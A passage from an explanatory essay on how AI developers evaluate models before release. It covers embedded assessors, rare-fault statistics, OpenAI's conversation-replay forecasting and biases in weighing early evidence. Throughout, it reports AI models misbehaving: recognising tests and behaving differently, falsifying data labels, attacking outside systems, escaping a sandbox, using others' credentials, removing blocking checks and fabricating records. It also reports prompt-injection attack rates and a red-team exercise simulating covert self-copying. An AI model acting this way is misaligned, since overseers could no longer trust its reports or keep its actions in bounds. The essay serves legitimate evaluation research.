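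OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Developers also worry that evaluators might pass secrets to a competitor. That explains some restrictions on devices and documents, but it explains less well why an assessor who has already seen training data cannot talk freely to the engineers who produced it.

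How much the restrictions matter depends on what each assessor is trying to establish. Without reading Slack, Apollo can probably judge whether a particular training run rewarded subversion, provided that Apollo rather than OpenAI chooses which records to examine. The restrictions matter more in a search for problems that nobody has thought of, which relies on chance remarks and browsing through files. Finding out whether a company follows its own safety rules relies on them too, and Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments covers this.

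Anthropic has made the broader promise and has also tried inside access. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how, for a METR report in 2026, a red-teamer worked inside Anthropic for three weeks with instructions to imagine that he was an evil Claude trying to run copies of itself without getting caught. He had a single task and a fixed end date, so the exercise was much closer to OpenAI's pilot than to the permanent access Amodei proposed.

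Most of OpenAI's programme concerns training and internal use, and none of its assessors can block a launch. The part closest to a release decision is a follow-up of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how OpenAI's alignment test results affect its decisions to release models.

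## How well do small early samples predict behaviour after release?

Six researchers working inside OpenAI will see more of a model than a partner customer with an API key, but all of its early testers together have far fewer conversations with it than the public does on launch day. If the testers report no faults, the model may be sound, its faults may be too rare to have turned up yet, or the testers may never have used it in a way that triggers them. The number of test conversations can be used to estimate how common an unseen fault is likely to be, but this estimate doesn't correct for testers who use the model differently from everyone else, and neither does adding more of the same kind of testers.

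### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *r* of conversations and testers hold *n* conversations. The chance that all of them are free of the fault is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a test of one million has about a 10% chance of catching it. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault will occur about ten times on the first day.

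Testers who have seen no fault can use the same formula to estimate how high its rate could still be. They set (1 − *r*)^*n*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row, equal to 0.05 and solve for *r*. For small rates the answer is very close to 3/*n*, so after *n* clean conversations testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean conversations, the upper limit is about 3 faults per million, or 300 a day at 100 million conversations a day. After ten thousand clean conversations, it is about 30,000 a day.

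These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero, but the limit is often higher than a clean result suggests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 staff coding tasks and graded any misbehaviour by severity. No action received the top grade, which is for actions that form part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to one such action in every 18,000 tasks.

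The number of trials also matters when comparing two models. Apollo Research gave models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and could have concluded that Astra never falsifies labels.

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent. Suppose 200 employees have 40,000 conversations in total and no fault appears. If the fault depends mainly on the person, for example because it affects only people who are becoming delusional, the useful sample size is closer to 200 than to 40,000. The upper limit on the share of users affected is then 3 in 200, or 1.5%. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when the sycophantic GPT-4o update was released, so 1.5% would be 7.5 million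 people.

The upper limit on the fault rate is also valid only if testers notice and report every fault they meet. If they report only one in ten, the limit after *n* trials with no reported faults rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*.

### Why more testers do not correct a skewed sample

Suppose a model goes badly wrong once in every 1,000 conversations with distressed people, and such conversations make up 2% of public use. The overall rate is then 20 per million. Partner companies that test the model on contracts and code have no such conversations, so they could run a million tasks, see nothing wrong, and calculate that the rate is below 3 per million. A second million would lower their limit to 1.5 per million, even further below the actual rate.

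Volunteers and first-week users skew the sample less obviously. People with a new model tend to try riddles, jokes and whatever the old model got wrong, and only later use it for routine work. A one-week preview therefore overrepresents the faults people find by experimenting and underrepresents those that appear only with repeated routine use, such as writing hundreds of ordinary emails.

Testers who use a system only briefly also miss anything that takes time to develop. Microsoft's Bing preview went wrong in very long chats, which most of its users never had. A ten-day trial cannot show whether people become attached to a chatbot over a month, however many people take part.

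The success of attacks is harder to predict from early samples, because determined attackers seek out the conversations in which a model fails. The formula for catching a fault also applies to their attempts, so a trick that succeeds 1% of the time has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files. Over 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated success rates of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. OpenAI would have learned very little about either rate from a few thousand ordinary conversations with partner customers.

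Small changes in the situation can also greatly change how often a fault occurs. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that were too hard for it, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither figure is the rate to expect after release, because customers will write both kinds of instructions, in proportions nobody knows in advance.

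### Models that recognise a test

A model can also bias test results if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Transformer found this awareness worrying because Astra is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Counting how often a model mentions a test misses the times it notices the test without mentioning it.

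*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), by the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a coding agent respects a warning or restriction it meets during a task. All six models did worse in the test, which is the opposite of the common worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is watching. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

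The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it passed 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, it passed 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. In a further experiment that varied the instructions, telling the model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose had a substantial effect, raising its score if the purpose was right and lowering it if the purpose was wrong.

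This evidence is early, since it covers six models and the tests only roughly match the real cases. But it makes some of the figures in Astra's favour harder to interpret. On a test also called Respecting Warnings, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at guessing what the test measures. A developer would need data from real use to distinguish these explanations.

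### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To get around both the skewed sample and the recognisable test, OpenAI reuses past conversations. It announced this method, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* in June 2026. The full study is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A third model graded the replies and counted the bad ones, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same count on its real conversations and compared the result with the forecast.

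The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task.

Across the three releases that the researchers forecast, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. That is close enough to be useful for planning, and few other kinds of early evidence give a rate. An expert's unease, for example, does not.

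The replays also largely solved the problem of models recognising tests, at least for chat. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of standard test transcripts as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they did not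 detect the rise in real use from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the result as 92 per cent, which sounds more precise than 12 out of 13. Even if the 13 cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 64 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Across all 27 cases, including those where little changed, predictions from the simulation were correct 20 times and those from the hard prompts 16 times.

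### Where the forecasts fell short

A developer could also forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, this worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but had no advantage on the average score the researchers chose in advance. Their significance test gave p = 0.66, meaning a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

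The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many respects, so there was often little change to predict. The simulation beat the naive forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Before release, however, a developer does not know which behaviours will change, so it needs to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a large change.

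Going by the rounded figures in the study's table of harmful-content rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. Of those 12, it got the direction right in 10, and the real change was that large in 7. Three of the other five were for GPT-5.2. For that model, the simulation forecast large falls in self-harm content, graphic violence and help with violent crime, but self-harm content barely fell, graphic violence stayed level, and help with violent crime became more common.

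The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the strictest part of the study, but not all of them were made before release. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the launch. After the launch they improved the simulation and, on 20 April, replaced the forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They later corrected two errors that had made the simulation look better than it was in comparison with the other methods. The only forecasts completed before release did not convincingly beat either the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or the naive forecast (p = 0.64). The researchers published all of this, which makes the study easier to trust than most of the evidence companies release about their own models.

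The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
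| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate in the first row tripled, which the simulation predicted almost exactly and the naive forecast would have missed entirely. The simulation's worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This happened 21 times as often as the simulation predicted, and the naive forecast would have been much closer.

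All five GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. A developer relying on them would have underestimated calculator hacking, invented facts, emotional dependence, extremism and made-up personal experiences. One release is too little to show that the method always forecasts too low, but anyone using it for a go or no-go decision would be wise to allow for missed faults.

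Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates but did not. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They had generated the replies with different software from what customers use, and say they have since fixed this. The fix is encouraging, but only forecasts for later models can show whether it worked.

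Part of the uncertainty comes from changes in how the public uses a model. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting its products during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all of the variation. Either way, a fair sample from one early week can be a poor guide to the following month.

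### What the replays cannot detect

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a fault slightly rarer than that would occur nearly 500 times daily.

New kinds of fault are harder to detect than known ones, because a single odd reply rarely stands out. When the researchers searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new misbehaviour, they assumed that their automated search would reliably spot a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. Under these assumptions, a search that found nothing could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 29 per million. The rule of three alone would have given a limit of about 4 per million.

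The researchers found that a simulation would have revealed one new behaviour, calculator hacking, before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But they ran that check after release, when they already knew what had gone wrong, and the behaviour was fairly common. The study's list of 20 behaviours includes reinforcing a user's delusions but not flattery, the fault that forced OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update. Replaying old conversations with the flawed GPT-4o could probably have measured its flattery within days, if somebody had thought to look for it.

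The grader is another possible weakness. The researchers used the same grader before and after release, which makes the comparison fair. But a grader that misses a certain kind of deception will miss it both times, so the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low.

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data. The study left out business customers, developers who use the API, and any conversation with an attached file. It also replayed only a single reply each time. The researchers say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the results in early experiments, but a fault that builds up over weeks would not show up in one reply and probably would not show up in five.

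The method also has difficulty with large jumps in ability, because people will ask a much more capable model for things that do not appear in the old conversations. The researchers warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps. The simulation is therefore least tested on the releases for which developers most need a forecast, since the last model's record is already a good guide to a small update.

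### Can anyone outside OpenAI check the forecasts?

OpenAI ran the study on its own models, with its own data and graders, and no outside group appears to have repeated it. Outsiders cannot do so directly because only OpenAI has the conversations. The researchers also tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. Replaying 100,000 of these chats with each new model gave forecasts that were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

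That is a modest loss for chats that are two or three years old and came from volunteers. But when the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's reasoning, which the grader uses to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, although with so few categories that difference could be due to chance. For an evaluator with three days and an API key, a rough forecast from public chats would still be a useful addition that the developer had not chosen.

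WildChat also shows the limits of a large sample of unrepresentative conversations. A hundred thousand chats is far more than any group of early testers produces, but their age alone may account for much of the lost accuracy. Some of the loss also comes from who agreed to take part.

### Newer results on coding agents

A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another AI model invent the result of each command, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a record of past results. In the June study, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

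OpenAI used this method for Astra's 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap is too large to be luck. However, although the simulation had looked almost real with the previous generation, the judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones only 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models.

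Test awareness does not seem to explain Astra's better result. When OpenAI compared only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. That comparison accounts only for awareness that a model writes down, which makes it a weaker check for Astra than for its predecessors. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' coding sessions differ from its customers', so the result is mainly evidence about risk inside the company. Infobae reports that by December OpenAI was warning more generally that models can spot inconsistencies in simulated tool results, even in replays of real conversations.

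### Searching for faults too rare to sample

When a fault is too rare to appear in a representative sample, a developer can sample more heavily from the kinds of use where it is most likely to occur. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, and only when an agent is working unattended overnight, which is 1% of use. Within that 1% the rate is 1 in 100,000, so a million replays of overnight sessions would produce the fault about ten times. The developer can then multiply the measured rate by 1% to estimate the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of skewed sampling as a next step. It requires a good guess about where the fault occurs, and old conversations contain no examples of what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had.

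Other researchers are working on ways to find such cases automatically. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests how well algorithms can find likely examples of a given rare behaviour in a model's output without searching everything the model might write. Its test behaviours are simple text patterns, such as swearing or switching languages. A computer can check these exactly, but recognising that an agent has exceeded its authority is much harder.

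OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, giving them a great deal of computing power to look for failures. According to Infobae, these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. Such auditors may quickly find faults that a very large sample of ordinary conversations would miss. But because they search for the worst cases, their findings don't show how often customers would encounter the same faults, and the developer still has to estimate that.

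## Do early signals get more weight than they deserve?

Even an accurate early forecast is of little use if the people deciding on a release give it the wrong weight. Many suspect that they rely too heavily on whatever they hear first. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have all found something like this, although the causes and even the direction of the effects vary. Hardly any of the research concerns AI, so applying it to a model release depends on analogies, some of them poor.

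### First impressions and last impressions

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read lists of adjectives to college students and asked them to describe a person who fit them. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities. Asch concluded that the first words set a direction and that listeners interpreted the later ones to fit it.

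He then read the list in both orders to another 24 students. Fourteen said their impression changed and ten said it did not. Some of those ten had waited for the whole list before making up their minds, which is an easy precaution for anyone reviewing a new model. In a further experiment, the word "evasive" came at the end of a list of mostly good qualities. Some students played it down or ignored it, while for others it undid the whole impression. A manager who hears one odd remark at the end of a good review could plausibly react either way.

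In Asch's experiments, small groups judged imaginary people from a few words. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an online record of attempts to repeat the work, lists a later study that found the order of the words had a small effect. It also lists a failed replication, but that study tested Asch's separate claim about the importance of the word "warm".

Later research suggests that the last item can matter more than the first. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of how people revise a belief as evidence arrives piece by piece. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that, in this model, the stronger a person's current belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it.

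A simplified version shows why order then matters. Suppose good news closes half the gap between a person's belief and certainty, and bad news cuts the belief in half. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a model is sound goes to 75% after good news and then to 37.5% after bad news. If the bad news comes first, they go to 25% and then to 62.5%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the latest item has the most influence. If the news is all good or all bad, the order makes no difference.

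Experiments support this. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), people gave too much weight to the latest item when the evidence conflicted, even after training meant to help them understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who resemble a release team more closely because they also collect evidence in stages about whether something is sound.

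A release team that updates its view after each test should therefore be most at risk of overreacting to the latest result. By The New York Times's account, the staff who thought the GPT-4o update felt off tried it after it had done well in A/B tests. Their objection was among the last evidence to arrive, yet the company released the update anyway. The order of the evidence does not seem to explain that decision, though a single case involving a company cannot refute a theory about individual judgement.

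### Copying earlier testers

People can also give early evidence too much weight by reasoning sensibly from what others did. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another and can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. In an informational cascade, each person rationally follows the others whatever their own information suggests.

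Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and three testers try it in turn. Each tester's own experience correctly indicates which it is 70% of the time, and each announces only whether to launch.

1. Ana has a good experience and recommends launching.
2. Ben can tell that Ana's experience was good. If his is good too, he will agree with her. If his is bad, the two experiences cancel out and he will toss a coin. He recommends launching.
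3. Chloe has a bad experience, which cancels out Ana's good one and leaves her with Ben's recommendation. Ben had an 85% chance of recommending a sound model and a 65% chance of recommending a faulty one. Chloe therefore puts the chance that the model is sound at 57%, and recommends launching it against her own experience.

Chloe would have said yes either way, so a fourth tester learns nothing from her and faces the same choice she did. That tester says yes too, as does everyone after. A hundred recommendations may then contain the information of only two testers.

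If the model is faulty, there is a 19.5% chance that the first two testers approve it and start a cascade. With a long line of testers, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives about a 25% chance that the group settles on the wrong answer, and adding more testers does not reduce that chance. Eleven testers who wrote down their verdicts separately and took a majority vote would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

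The theory implies that a group learns more when its expert testers speak last, because if the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else defers to them. It also helps if testers describe what they saw as well as giving a verdict, because enough contrary reports will eventually change people's minds. Cascades break easily, since one piece of public evidence, even if slightly weaker than a single tester's own experience, can make people start using their own information again.

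The analogy fits much better when people can see each other's opinions, as when staff discuss a new model in a shared Slack channel or customers read other customers' praise on launch day. It fits less well for A/B tests, where users cannot see each other's choices, and for outside evaluators, who mostly work separately. The bolt.new testers who kept their first impressions of Claude Opus 4.6 to themselves took the right precaution. Cascades can also work against a launch. If Ana and Ben had both disliked the model, Chloe would have rejected it even after a good experience of her own.

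### How much an early rating can change the final one

Two large experiments show that early popularity can affect later judgements. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

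Every song started with zero downloads in all eight worlds, yet different songs succeeded in different worlds, which would be unlikely if quality alone decided success. In every world with visible counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. These differences grew when the researchers ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them across the page. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

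*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, used false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effects of positive and negative early ratings separately on a news site whose readers vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25%. Fake negative ratings had no lasting effect overall. Taylor's own summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), explains that some readers followed a negative rating while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out.

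This is the best experimental evidence that early praise lasts longer than early criticism. But the negative ratings were false, so readers were right to correct them, and the experiment does not show what happens to a true early complaint. Voters also lose nothing by misjudging a comment, whereas a developer that ignores a true complaint may have to withdraw a product.

The experiment applies to a public preview but not to a company's private A/B test, where users cannot see one another's ratings. If the first people to post about a new model are enthusiasts, later users will try it expecting to be impressed, and some of their praise will echo the first posts.

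### Medical trials that stop early

Researchers running a medical trial often check the results before it ends, and may stop it early if the treatment seems to be working very well. Early results fluctuate a lot because they rest on few patients, so a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that had not stopped early. The relative risk, which is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show about 43%. If the others showed no benefit, the stopped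 trials would typically show 29%.

The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, a review of surgical trials, cites an earlier survey of 143 trials that stopped early, half of which had recorded 66 events or fewer. For 39 of the 63 questions that Bassler and colleagues examined, the pooled results of trials that had not stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

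Several statisticians objected to the comparison in letters published under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor pointed out that a trial can stop early for benefit only if its results look very good. Grouping trials by whether they stopped early therefore partly groups them by their results, so the stopped trials were bound to look better. Susan Ellenberg and two colleagues agreed that stopped trials tend to overstate the benefit, but called the bias modest and said existing methods could correct it. They thought it would be wrong to keep giving patients an inferior treatment to get a more precise estimate.

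The researchers replied that the exaggeration remained when they compared the stopped trials with all the trials together. The ratio was then 0.85, which would make a 20% reduction look like about 32%. This figure is probably safer, since the critics were right that the first comparison exaggerates the gap. But even a small error matters to someone who has only the stopped trial to go on, and a company deciding whether to release a model is usually in that position.

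The parallel with software is close if a company checks an A/B test every day and launches as soon as the new version looks better. No published account describes OpenAI doing this with the GPT-4o update. Similarly, if a developer watches many measures and pauses when one crosses a limit, the fault will tend to look worse at that moment than it is. This does not apply to a one-off incident such as a sandbox escape, because it is not a fluctuating measurement.

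### The best of 27 variants

The clearest AI example of an inflated early signal comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess ratings come from game results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. It found none from academic labs.

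Testing many versions makes the highest-scoring one look better than it is. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ because different visitors asked different questions. A standard error is the typical size of this chance variation, and the highest of the 27 scores would on average be about two standard errors above the true value.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect is in practice. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% margins. The best of 27 identical copies would then appear about 22 points better than it was.

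Real versions are not identical, so choosing the best one is sensible. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059 in the same experiment, and that gap is probably partly real. If real differences between versions were about as large as the chance variation, the winner of 27 would score about 31 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would be luck. The company would have chosen a better model, but it would believe and advertise about twice the real improvement.

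Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which, as they disclosed, competes with the companies they criticised and had its own models on the leaderboard. Their simulations are also hard to rely on, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. But the main argument does not depend on the simulations or on who made it.

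The advantage a model gains by luck in private testing shrinks as more votes come in. If a model collects three times as many votes after its release as it had before, and the site pools them, a 22-point advantage falls to about five. But journalists and customers pay most attention to the score on launch day. Singh and colleagues accepted that there are good reasons to test privately, but they wanted the site to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three.

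The GPT-4o engineers also used A/B tests to help choose among many versions. A test on ChatGPT can include far more people than one on Chatbot Arena, so luck probably accounted for little of the winning version's lead. But a larger sample does not remove users' bias towards flattery, and picking the top scorer from many versions increases the effect of that bias.

Training on users' votes has a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the site's questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

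### The case that people react too slowly

A long line of research has also found that people give new evidence too little weight. In an example the psychologist Ward Edwards published in 1968, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that it is the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is about 97%. Edwards called this conservatism. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews the large literature on this and related errors.

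People who react too little to each new fact stay close to what they believed at the start, so slow revision can make first impressions seem too influential. In a release review, the starting view is usually that the model will launch, so a team that reacts too little to every test, good or bad, could launch too often.

Companies do sometimes discount early warnings, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update and Microsoft apparently did with Bing. But these cases became famous because the warnings were right. When testers dislike a model that turns out to be fine, it rarely gets reported. Without knowing how often testers are wrong in this way, we can't tell whether companies generally ignore them too much.

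### Which signals count too much in AI releases?

One hypothesis that would connect these findings is that companies give too much weight to signals that are favourable, numerical and scheduled, such as a good A/B result, and too little to signals that are unfavourable, verbal and unscheduled, such as a worried message from an employee.

No published study appears to test this directly. None seems to have followed release decisions inside an AI company and recorded how much each piece of evidence counted, or compared what reviewers with early access say about AI models with what ordinary customers say later. The best available evidence is a handful of cases that companies or journalists have described.

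| Early signal | Favourable? | Form | Scheduled? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update: A/B results | Yes | Numbers | Yes | Launched |
| GPT-4o update: testers' unease | No | Words | Yes | Launched anyway |
| Bing chatbot: complaint on a forum | No | Words | No | Apparently missed it |
| OpenAI's long-running model: sandbox escape | No | An event | No | Paused staff access |
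| GPT-6 Astra: cybersecurity tests | No | Mostly numbers | Yes | Slowed work, then launched with safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: behaviour in internal tests | No | Not published | Yes | Cancelled the release |

Three of the five unfavourable signals delayed or stopped something, so the idea that companies neglect bad news fits these cases poorly. Whether a signal came from a planned check does not explain much either, since OpenAI acted on an unplanned escape and overrode its planned spot checks.

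The claim about words fits better, since both signals that failed were verbal. But vague wording cannot be the whole explanation, because although the GPT-4o testers' remark was vague, the complaint on Microsoft's forum was specific.

These cases provide even less evidence about whether companies give good news too much weight. Only one row in the table is favourable, because a launch that goes well after good test results does not lead to an investigation. The experiment on comment ratings and the medical trials both suggest that good early numbers mislead people, but neither involved a company deciding whether to sell a product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that selective testing inflates AI models' scores, but not that an inflated score led any company to launch a model it should have held back.

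Another explanation for the GPT-4o launch is commercial, since the return visits counted in the A/B test were also a business goal. A manager who gives that figure a lot of weight may be judging the evidence well and pursuing growth. Hiding the first results from testers, or asking experts to speak last, would not change that motive.

Developers could test the hypothesis with records they probably already have. Before each launch, a company could write down what its spot testers, evaluators and A/B results each suggested, then check a month later which had been right. After several launches, it would see whose doubts deserved the most attention.

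## How should evidence that arrives in stages be weighed?

A developer that kept a record of which early warnings had turned out to be right could use it to weigh the next warning with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability. The developer starts with an estimate of how likely a serious fault is, then adjusts it for each new observation using that observation's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the model is faulty than if it is sound.

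The arithmetic is easiest with odds. If one model in ten has a serious fault, there is one faulty model for every nine sound ones, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

An observation with a likelihood ratio of 5 makes the odds of a fault five times as high, and one with a ratio of 1/5 cuts them to a fifth. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the observation looks.

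Under Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent observation, and the order makes no difference. An expert's doubt therefore counts for as much on the first day of testing as on the last. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model of how people revise beliefs, however, the latest item has the most influence.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of a company's new models have a serious fault (all the numbers in this example are invented). The company runs an A/B test on each model, which gives a good result for 90% of sound models and 80% of faulty ones. An expert also tries each model by hand and has doubts about 10% of sound models and 50% of faulty ones.

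1. Before any testing, the odds of a fault are 1/9.
2. The A/B result is good. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so the odds fall slightly and the chance of a fault goes from 10% to 9%.
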